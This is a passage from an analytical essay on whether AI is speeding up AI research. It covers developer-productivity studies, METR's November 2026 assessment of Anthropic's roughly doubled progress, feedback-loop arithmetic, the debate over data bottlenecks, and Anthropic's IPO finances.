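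Adopting a tool may also coincide with a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check this, the study compared coding agents with tools that don't use AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while commits rose 23% after the adoption of Docker, a program for packaging software. They rose 109% after the adoption of coding agents, so a busy period could explain only a small part of that increase.

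More new apps appeared on the Apple and Google app stores and among Chrome extensions, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four marketplaces in the study. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them.

The loss could be smaller at an AI laboratory than among these developers. Its researchers use much of the code they write, so a tool can be useful the day they write it, without a release or a customer. The study does not cover companies' internal software, and it counts a release with ten improvements the same as a release with one. On the other hand, agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, whom laboratory engineers probably resemble more. Anthropic has also found that human review delays its code, so it has at least one of the same bottlenecks.

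### What a sound measurement would need

The first requirement is to measure the value of the research, since time saved and lines written can both rise much faster than its value. METR recommends asking managers, or staff who study productivity, how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become, because they may be less biased than the people doing the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* advises Anthropic to frame its questions differently, survey more people and offer more finely graded answer choices. METR would also like to survey the same people repeatedly, to compare their predictions with their later reports.

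Better surveys would still need an experiment to check them against. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to work without AI. It could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, so nobody could hold any back, but the tasks would be less like real work. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of them might refuse to join.

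An experiment inside a laboratory could avoid the refusals by giving some researchers the newest model and others the previous one, since few people would mind using the older model for a month. The comparison would also come closer to measuring how much the next improvement in AI adds to research, which is what the feedback loop depends on.

Such a trial would have to be large or compare models that are far apart on ECI. The loop sustains itself if each ECI point adds 15% to research effort, and the current estimate is 9%. METR's second trial produced an interval 24 percentage points wide for its new developers, which is far too wide to distinguish 9% from 15%. The difference would be easier to see between two models five points apart, because the better model would increase research effort by about 54% at 9% per point and double it at 15%. The laboratory would still have to account for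 the part of research effort that comes from chips.

Results from even a good trial go out of date quickly. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three company trials, covering 4,867 developers in total, and found that autocomplete increased the number of completed tasks by 26%. They published this in February 2025, the same month Anthropic previewed Claude Code, a far more capable kind of tool. The participant in METR's first trial thought it would be a mistake to cite the result as current even three months later.

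The effect can also change while researchers are measuring it. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits among the earliest adopters of Claude Code leveled off for months, then rose sharply once Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. An average over the whole period would not have described the gain well either before or after the release. METR notes that trials comparing work with and without AI may also become more expensive, because the extra effort of working without AI keeps growing.

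## Whether a whole laboratory's progress has sped up

If every researcher at a company worked twice as fast, its models might still improve at the old pace, because the extra work could have to wait for chips or code review. A more direct test is to measure how quickly the company's models improve. METR did this at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that progress there was about twice as fast as before.

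### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes METR's list of what it could see, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the use of training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. METR also saw headcounts, staff surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own, and it held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

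METR's main public result uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's simpler version, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

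Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It makes sense that this range is wider than the confidence interval, which allows for noise in the scores but not for the chance that the index measures the wrong thing or that the earlier period was unusual. The team disagreed, although most of those who worked on the project came to accept the doubling.

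METR's staff had not expected this result. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of part of METR's report, gives their reasons. Improvements get harder to find and depend on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. Ryan Greenblatt, whose rule of thumb Kwa used, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. METR's staff changed their minds, which is some evidence that they did not simply find what they were looking for.

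### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. More compute improves Anthropic's models every year, but if compute grows by the same factor each year, it adds about the same number of points to the index each year. Compute could speed up progress only if it grew faster than before.

A laboratory's progress could speed up because of more staff, more experiments, better data, a good human idea, or AI. Infobae reports that METR estimates the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though METR considers the estimate very uncertain. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR thinks AI's contribution has grown over time.

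The 80% applies to the acceleration, not to all progress. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20. AI would account for eight of the ten extra points, and without it the index would rise by 12. Progress would therefore be about 1.67 times as fast with AI as without it, even though the pace has doubled.

People still do much of the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up R&D mainly by assisting them rather than by contributing fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

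The staff's own estimates are far higher than METR's. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model claimed a 12-fold productivity gain, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR discounts these polls because people answered with little effort, and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (spring 2026) estimates that if AI made staff four times as fast, AI progress would be 1.75 times as fast. If the same relationship held for other gains, AI would have to make staff about 3.5 times as fast to produce the 1.67-fold effect above. A 12-fold gain would make progress about 2.7 times as fast even if nothing else had changed, which is near the top of METR's range. The author's best guess at the time was that AI made Anthropic's staff only about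 1.55 times as fast, which would have sped up progress by about 19%.

### Why the acceleration is hard to see from outside

thezvi acknowledges that the public data on Anthropic's released models could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Such a jump might come from one unusually large training run or one good idea, and it would not mean that research had become permanently faster.

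An analyst needs several models from after a jump to tell whether it was a one-time gain or a lasting change in the rate of progress. The table shows two cases for an invented index that starts at 100 and used to rise by 10 points a year. In the first, the index gains an extra five points by April 2026 and then returns to its old rate. In the second, it rises by 20 points a year throughout.

| Date | One-off jump | Lasting faster pace |
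|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 100 | 100 |
| April 2026 | 110 | 110 |
| July 2026 | 112.5 | 115 |
| October 2026 | 115 | 120 |

The two cases are identical in April and only 2.5 points apart in July, a difference that noise could easily hide. They are easier to tell apart in the following months. Anthropic had three unreleased models from this period, which METR knew as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October. The single jump no longer explains the data well when the newest internal models are included.

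Outsiders will eventually see many of these models, or others like them. If Anthropic always released a model three months after finishing it, the public record would show the same acceleration three months late. A growing delay is more misleading. Suppose the best internal model used to improve by 10 points a year and now improves by 20, while the delay before release grows from one month to four over half a year. The public would see only three months' worth of progress in those six months, or five points. That is still 10 points a year, so a laboratory could double its pace without any visible change in how fast its released models improve.

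Such delays could become more common as laboratories hold back models for safety reasons. Outside observers would then be least likely to see the most capable models, which are the most informative about acceleration. They could still learn something from released models, but a steady public trend would be weak evidence that progress inside the laboratories had not sped up.

Public measures did show an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of capability. It fitted several straight and upward-bending curves to past data and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The public index sped up when these models arrived in 2024.

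That acceleration began before AI agents did much of the laboratories' work, so a faster pace does not by itself show that AI caused it. The earlier acceleration also overlaps with METR's comparison period, which starts in March 2024. If Anthropic benefited from reasoning models when its rivals did, much of that gain is already in the baseline. If it benefited later, part of its recent acceleration could be catching up. Epoch AI's public index would help distinguish these cases because it covers models from many developers, while METR's result covers one company.

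METR has not published an equivalent assessment of OpenAI. In September, OpenAI released figures on how long its agents run and how often they succeed. These figures describe how its researchers work, so they cannot show whether its models are improving faster than before.

### Anthropic's own estimates and its threshold

Anthropic had been reporting some acceleration before METR published its findings. Two of Anthropic's estimates appeared in system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

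| Estimate | How much faster |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | Significantly faster with AI, but not twice as fast |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, November 2026 | 1.9 times on the AECI |

The August entry comes from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), and thezvi gives both system-card figures. The figures do not show that Anthropic's pace rose from 1.5 to 1.9 times the old rate in a few weeks. The 1.5 figure was a minimum, and METR explained that its own figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because its figure included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

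These estimates matter partly because Anthropic has set a threshold for what it calls "dramatic acceleration". The Redwood Research post describes it as a twofold speed-up, and *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". In August Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' findings that it probably had.

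Part of the disagreement may come from using different comparisons. The definition quoted on LessWrong compares today's pace with the pace before AI helped. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic is at or very near that definition's threshold, and may be slightly past it because engineers were already using Claude Code during the last months of the baseline. But Benzinga describes Anthropic as comparing its research pace with how fast it would move today without AI. In the earlier example, that ratio is only 1.67 because some of the acceleration has other causes. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate for this ratio to reach 2.

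Anthropic's August report rated the risk from automated R&D as "low". A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), says the company held this view with noticeably less conviction than before. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks were no longer informative because the models did too well on them. METR reviewed the public report, a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

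METR had found a related fault in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D, partly because it overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR says this is now happening, with people still in charge of the work.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands relative to its safety policy. In August, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he expected the laboratory to change the threshold or find some way to ignore it. A definition that allows two comparisons makes this easier, because a company can choose the one it has not yet met.

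### Reasons to doubt the estimate

The most serious limitation is that the public cannot check most of the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say that the redactions affected the evidence for them. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal for a question this important. The redacted evidence might not settle the question anyway, because researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it.

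McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says they are there because the details are commercially sensitive and because explaining exactly what drives the acceleration could help other developers go faster. The second reason is plausible, because knowing which research tasks gained most from AI would help a competitor. It also gives Anthropic more reason to keep evidence of acceleration secret as that evidence gets better.

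Another limitation is that the AECI measures tasks whose results are easy to check. That ease of checking also makes AI best at improving models on such tasks, so the index may rise faster than general usefulness. A company could double its rate of progress on coding problems while its models improved no faster at running a business or planning a research programme. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and is less sure how far the acceleration extends beyond them.

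A ratio can also be high because the old rate was slow, and METR thinks Anthropic's early rate, from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually low. If a more normal rate in the example were 12.5 points a year instead of 10, the same 19 points would be an acceleration of only about 1.5 times. METR also warns that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

METR's estimate could also be too low. The German reprint lists signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and cases in which the AECI grew more slowly than models' real-world effects. More automation of research could also speed up progress after October, which an average over the past year would not reflect.

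Sceptics can also object to the timing. Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later in November, in what KSL says could be the largest such offering ever, and investors are likely to welcome a finding that the company's AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic invited METR and decided what the public could see, and two of its researchers gathered and analysed data for the project. McCandlish says the company began the process earlier in the year "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate", so it already had some idea of what METR might find.

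On the other hand, METR does not accept payment for its assessments, though METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that AI companies, including Anthropic, give it model access and usage credits. METR also contradicted Anthropic's risk report. And a finding that AI is speeding up AI research could encourage regulation as well as investment, particularly after Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. None of this rules out bias, but it makes it less likely that the finding was designed to sell shares.

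The best remedy would be for a second group to examine the same evidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports this, and thinks legislators should see METR's full report. Regulators could also examine it confidentially, so that competitors wouldn't see the details. For now, METR's assessment is the strongest evidence for premise 3, that using AI speeds up progress despite bottlenecks, but its estimate covers only one company and one kind of capability.

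### Why a doubled pace does not show a self-sustaining loop

The acceleration is self-sustaining only if progress would keep speeding up after Anthropic stopped hiring people and buying chips, which METR did not measure. Training compute kept growing, though no faster than before, and as far as outsiders can tell, the other inputs kept growing too. Even a weak feedback loop can double the pace of progress when such inputs keep growing.

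In a settled loop, a gain of g multiplies the pace that outside inputs alone would produce by 1/(1 − g). In the earlier example, the index rises by 20 points a year with AI and would rise by 12 without it, so 12/(1 − g) = 20 and g is 0.4, well below the threshold of 1.

This calculation cannot show that the loop is below the threshold, because the formula applies only if it is. At a value of 1 or more, the pace of progress would never settle, and no pace entered into the formula would give such a value. A loop that had just become self-sustaining could also double the pace of progress before speeding it up much further, so the doubling is compatible with both a weak loop and a strong one.

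The difference would appear later. With a gain of 0.4 and steady growth in staff and chips, the index in the example would keep rising by about 20 points a year. With a gain above 1, the yearly rise would grow, perhaps to 40 and then 80, until something else limited it. Even a year of further acceleration would not settle which case applies, because a weak loop takes time to have its full effect and the gain may change as models improve.

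METR thinks there is a significant risk of faster acceleration. It saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it is not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. The finding also doesn't rule out a low limit on acceleration. If a shortage of chips for experiments limited progress to six times its old pace, a laboratory at twice the old pace might notice little difficulty.

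Mowshowitz draws a stronger conclusion, writing that on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. If that trend holds, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Both extrapolations assume that the remaining work is as easy to automate as the work AI already does, but METR's interviews suggest that people still make the most important contributions.

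## Whether a laboratory can improve general ability without the outside world

METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but only on well-specified tasks, where a computer can usually check the result. Premise 4 is that the gains extend to abilities that matter outside AI research. The strongest objection to this premise from the normal-technology view is that models may be able to learn most kinds of work only by doing it for real users. Diffusion would then be a source of capability that a laboratory could not skip.

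### The outside-world speed limit

Narayanan argued this point with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation. Like a self-driving car, an agent that books travel improves by learning from failures that its developers did not foresee. Developers have to wait for those failures to happen, and they need people who are willing to use a system that still makes mistakes. Narayanan thinks models can learn to handle unusual cases without engineers writing a rule for each one, but he expects much of that learning to take place in real organizations doing real tasks.

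The harm that errors cause matters as well as the supply of data. Narayanan finds agents that shop online less useful than tools that research a question and write a report, because a mistake in a report usually does less damage than a wrong purchase. A developer can release a report-writing tool while it still makes many mistakes, and gather experience quickly. A shopping agent has to be fairly reliable before many people will try it.

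Cotra thinks a laboratory might get around the limit by training a model mostly on games, code, simulations and the laboratory's own work, so that it needs little experience of anything else. For example, she suggests that 10 million attempts at video games might cut the number of real-world examples a model needs to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. A reduction of that size could save decades. If 100 hospital wards each provided three examples a day, one per shift, collecting 10 million would take 91 years and collecting 10,000 would take 33 days.

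She also disagrees about why agents are unreliable. She thinks they are still worse than people at noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples, and that if they caught up in both, developers might not have to remove failures one by one. Narayanan replied that he had seen no sign that more computing power alone would make agents reliable, although he accepts that a fast solution is logically possible.

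Finally, Cotra suspects that laboratories put only enough work into products to keep investors interested. A good personal assistant is hard to build today but would be much easier after AI research had accelerated. If she is right, a lack of reliable products is weak evidence about what a laboratory could soon do.

### "The Goodhart Singularity"

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives the most detailed argument for the speed limit. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, warns that his claims are bombastic and that part of the argument is a guess. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated laboratory to keep raising its benchmark scores and to appear to approach superintelligence, while its models improve much less at work outside the laboratory. His argument has three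 steps, and each applies very differently to proving theorems and to running a hospital ward.

**Skill needs practice.** Reed points out that models could outscore law graduates on the bar exam when they were still far from able to practise law. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, which describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a frontier model. That work would be unnecessary if models that gained some skills gained the rest along with them.

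A laboratory can give a model almost unlimited practice at theorems, because proof-checking software rejects any invalid step within seconds or minutes. On a hospital ward, a model would have to decide which patient needs a doctor first or who can go home, and it would find out hours or weeks later whether it was right. Nurses also need practice, but they need far fewer examples than current models do. This part of the argument therefore shows that models need some experience of a job, but not how much.

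**Laboratories lack the data.** Learning more from each example does not help if there are no examples. Reed argues that for most jobs the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of people doing the work. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Programming is the main exception, since the code on the internet is the work itself. He guesses that without the internet, bringing AI to its present level at coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

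Mathematics is like programming in this respect, although published proofs leave out the failed attempts. A hospital ward falls somewhere in between. Its records list temperatures, drugs and transfers, but they rarely show the judgement involved, such as why a nurse was worried before the readings changed or how she persuaded a busy doctor to come. The records also belong to the hospital.

**Simulation cannot fill the gap.** One reason is that a laboratory cannot tell whether a skill has improved if it never sees real results. Reed cites a finding that the maintainers of the software projects in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. Suppose graders accept 60 solutions out of 100 and maintainers would accept 31. If a new model raised the graders' figure to 70, a laboratory that saw only that figure would record an improvement,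 even if maintainers would still accept only 31.

Reed's other reason, which he considers more fundamental but more speculative, is that some information does not exist until people react to something. He takes this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring out knowledge that no planner has. A simulated customer can only have the preferences that its designers or their AI already know.

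This step barely applies to proofs, because a proof that is valid in the laboratory is valid everywhere. It does apply to hospital wards, where Duke University Hospital could not have learned from patient records alone that the alarms of its earlier warning system would wear out the staff. Once people had seen the problem, they could include it in a simulation, so the limit is most severe when AI first enters a new setting.

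Reed extends the argument to methods of learning. Automated researchers might try to invent one that lets AI learn quickly on the job, but he doubts they could tell a good method from a bad one without varied real problems to test it on. Still, he thinks superintelligence is possible and that the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years. His argument therefore supports a limit on how fast capability can grow, but not everything else in the normal-technology view.

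### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues represent this disagreement in their model by dividing capability into two kinds. Narrow capabilities help improve algorithms, and broad capabilities help produce goods and services in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so the loop could sustain itself even if broad capabilities barely improved.

The pace at which broad capability improves is

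pace of algorithmic efficiency × broad capability added by each gain in efficiency.

Broad capability accelerates only if the time needed to double efficiency shrinks by a larger proportion than the broad capability each doubling adds. In the invented example below, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last but adds only 60% as much broad capability.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time taken | Broad capability added | Added per month |
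|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 10 points | 0.83 points |
| Second | 9 months | 6 points | 0.67 points |
| Third | 6.75 months | 3.6 points | 0.53 points |

The laboratory's research accelerates, while improvement in everything else slows down. If each doubling instead added 90% as much as the last, the monthly gain would rise from 0.83 points to 1.0 and then 1.2, and improvement in both kinds of capability would accelerate.

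A lack of data might limit how much automated research improves general ability. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization tasks, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest that larger models might surpass people at improving algorithms while a lack of data holds them back elsewhere. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad ones. A narrow acceleration could still matter outside AI, since it might include software, mathematics and perhaps the computational chemistry behind new materials. They call the sharp division between narrow and broad capabilities a strong simplification.

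On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each tenfold increase in training compute has added about the same number of points over a very wide range of compute. Assuming that better algorithms work like more compute, Cunningham and colleagues guess that they have also contributed steadily. However, the index favours tasks with checkable answers, so it could rise steadily even if each gain did less and less for a model's ability to run a hospital ward.

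### Learning methods that carry over

Reed and his critics agree that trained models often transfer poorly to unfamiliar work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that the method of learning can transfer even when the trained model does not. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero mastered both games with the same learning method. Researchers developed the transformer for text and later used it for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but people can also use it to learn string theory.

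On this view, a laboratory would have to find a method that learns from as few examples as a person does and then apply it to nursing, but would not have to teach a model nursing inside a data centre. Researchers could develop the method on code and mathematics, then test how quickly it learns an unfamiliar computer game, specialized accounting software or a badly designed government IT system. Forethought argues that success across such different tasks would be strong evidence that the method would also work in the physical world.

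This is a good answer to Reed's claim that automated researchers would have nothing to test a learning method on. The historical cases give less support to the claim about learning from few examples, because AlphaZero and the transformer still needed huge amounts of practice or data in each new field. People are a better precedent for learning from few examples. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, though the teenager also draws on more than 15 years of seeing, moving and judging what other people will do.

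Forethought is unsure how much better language models have become at learning efficiently from data. It expects them to eventually match people through some combination of better training methods, learning during use, AI-made data and new approaches. It assumes that an intelligence explosion in AI research has already happened, but concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay one. Models trained by reinforcement learning still seem to apply what they learn fairly narrowly. If this continues, laboratories may need separate practice data for most parts of AI research, including research taste.

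Data could also slow the loop after it starts. Laboratories now improve their training data partly by drawing on what human experts know, which becomes harder once models surpass the experts' knowledge. Models also learn today's methods from millions of human-written explanations and examples, which would not exist for methods that AI had just invented. Forethought expects these problems to slow every step by a similar proportion. If each step took 50% longer, for example, steps of 12, 9 and 6.75 months would become 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and progress would still accelerate.

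### Buying and recording experience

Laboratories already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to Transformer, and by some guesses they use around 20% of their computing power to generate data. Part of the money buys practice environments that experts help to design. For instance, a laboratory could pay nurses to write realistic cases and grade a model's decisions, which would give it some of the judgement missing from hospital records.

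Experts are scarce, however. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for several frontier laboratories. One of its projects needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and he told Transformer that there are only so many of them to hire. Anyone who goes too fast will "just produce slop", he said. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, also names "data and compute bottlenecks" as obstacles to self-improvement in *RSI Is the New AGI*. Both companies sell practice environments, so both men have a commercial interest in saying that good data are hard to get.

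Recording people at work might be quicker. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies may refuse to share what makes them competitive, but Forethought thinks laboratories could pay them very well or offer each company an AI that its competitors couldn't use. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion. Hospitals would probably take longer, because patients have a right to privacy and a hospital that refuses to take part is less likely to lose business to a rival.

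Reed expects recording to take much longer to produce results. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he told Transformer, a laboratory would need months of recordings just to begin. The first attempt would fail, and engineers would then have to learn to use this new kind of data. He thinks such delays could add several years. Recordings also show the results of human decisions, while a model on a hospital ward would make different decisions and have to learn from those.

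Both sides therefore expect AI to need experience from outside the laboratory, but they disagree about how much. The amount matters for the normal-technology view because some experience can be collected without diffusion. For example, a thousand nurses could record their work with cameras without any hospital having to reorganize its work around AI. If a few months of recordings were enough, a laboratory could acquire a broad capability before many organizations had adopted AI.

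A laboratory also gains experience by using its own agents. Anthropic describes how its staff went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to having agents edit entire files. Engineers can study the failures that occur when agents do this real work. Reed accepts that a laboratory benefits from being its own customer in coding and in some marketing, communications and legal work. AI companies also recruit staff, buy equipment and negotiate contracts, so models could learn a good deal of office work from internal use, though they would learn very little about caring for patients.

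### Evidence that would favour each side

Narayanan told Cotra what would change his mind. The table combines his answers with results that Reed's argument would predict.

| Observation | View it would support |
|---|---|
| A model trained almost entirely in a laboratory can drive a car, or talk to a client and draft an effective legal complaint | Abilities transfer |
| An agent can shop or plan a wedding reliably, even if it is slow and expensive | Abilities transfer |
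| Laboratories let AI lead teams and make large purchases | Abilities transfer |
| Benchmark scores rise quickly, but people who use the models at work notice little improvement | The outside world sets the pace |
| Each new skill still needs its own experts and practice environments | The outside world sets the pace |

Cotra points out that testing whether a model's skills transfer to new tasks requires knowing what it trained on, which companies do not disclose. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether an agent that plans weddings well transferred its skills from games or trained on thousands of wedding-planning examples that its developer bought. She and Narayanan both support rules requiring companies to reveal more about how they use AI internally.

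There are few direct measurements of progress on work that is hard to check. Narayanan's own small test is to play rock-paper-scissors with a chatbot and let it go first. He wins every time, and when he asked one model why, it answered that he must be good at reading robot minds. By April 2025, a newer reasoning model recognized that he was choosing his moves to beat it but was still confused about taking turns, so better reasoning had only partly made up for its poor grasp of the situation.

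The more recent evidence weakly favours the speed limit. In May 2026 Reed wrote that after more than a year of heavy reinforcement learning, he had seen no compelling evidence that its benefits spread widely. In September Forethought, which argues for the opposite conclusion, also called this spread fairly limited. Their agreement makes it less likely that either is picking convenient evidence. But both are describing current training methods, and Forethought's argument depends on methods nobody has invented yet.

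Newer models did better in Anthropic's test of deciding what to do when a researcher has taken an unproductive detour. This improvement in research taste is the clearest sign of progress on something hard to check. However, laboratories can practise AI research more than any other work, so both sides would expect models to get better at it. It would be much better evidence for premise 4 if a model with almost no medical practice improved similarly at making decisions on a hospital ward.

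## Whether laboratories can advance without selling to the wider economy

Premise 5 is that a laboratory can pay for its research, including chips and recordings of people at work, without broad adoption of its products. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which published a prospectus in October 2026 and whose shares began trading on 19 November.

### How capability pays for more capability

A better model brings in more revenue or attracts more investment. The laboratory spends the money on chips and data, which make the next model better still. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model, which then has three channels:

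- AI improves algorithms directly. This is the research loop, with an estimated gain of 0.56.
- Revenue pays for larger training runs and more data, which raise capability even if nobody improves an algorithm.
- Revenue pays for chips to run experiments and research agents, which produce better algorithms.

Progress keeps accelerating if the strengths of the three channels add up to more than 1. Suppose a 1% gain in capability raised revenue by 2%, and the laboratory eventually bought 2% more computing power and data. If each 1% increase in computing power and data raised capability by 0.2%, the second channel would have a strength of 0.4. Adding the research loop's 0.56 would bring the total to 0.96, so a third channel with a strength above 0.04 would take it past 1. Nobody knows the true values, and Cunningham and colleagues list five responses that researchers would still have to estimate.

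The number of chips would grow, so this would not be self-sustaining acceleration in the earlier sense. It would also be slower than the research loop. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so this year's revenue mostly pays for chips that arrive next year or later.

In the model, "output" can mean either a country's GDP or one company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the loop already operates within single companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, or roughly 0.2% of American GDP, so it could double without visibly changing national output.

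### What customers pay for and what investors pay for

The table gives the main figures from Anthropic's filings, as reported in The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited accounts for 2025. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the Financial Times verified the accounts.

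| | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | 38% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | 96% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion | 97% |

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge. Investors hold notes they can exchange for shares, and accounting rules treat a rise in the value of those notes as a loss for the company.

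In 2025, investors paid for most of what both companies did. By 2026, customers were paying for nearly all of Anthropic's work, including research. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on running Claude for customers and 19 cents on marketing and fees to partners, such as the cloud companies that resell it. The remaining 66 cents of each dollar added up to about $10.8 billion. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use.

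By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It will need that money to meet its contractual commitments, which The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* puts at $895.4 billion. Nearly all of that is for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. Many of the contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the chips.

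Anthropic raised about $79.4 billion by selling shares in November. Another $26 billion came from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). These companies make chips or rent out computing power, so they gain when Anthropic spends more on either.

OpenAI was planning for years of losses. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reported that it expected annualized revenue of $20 billion by the end of 2025, a $47 billion loss in 2028 and no profit until 2030. Such plans quickly become outdated, as the same article gave Anthropic's 2026 revenue forecast as $15.2 billion, and the company earned more than twice that in nine months.

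### If a laboratory stopped selling its best model

Anthropic's figures make it possible to estimate what a laboratory would gain and lose by keeping its best model for its own research. The estimate makes five assumptions:

- Anthropic starts with $237 billion, which is its cash and short-term investments at the end of September plus the money from November. It raises nothing more.
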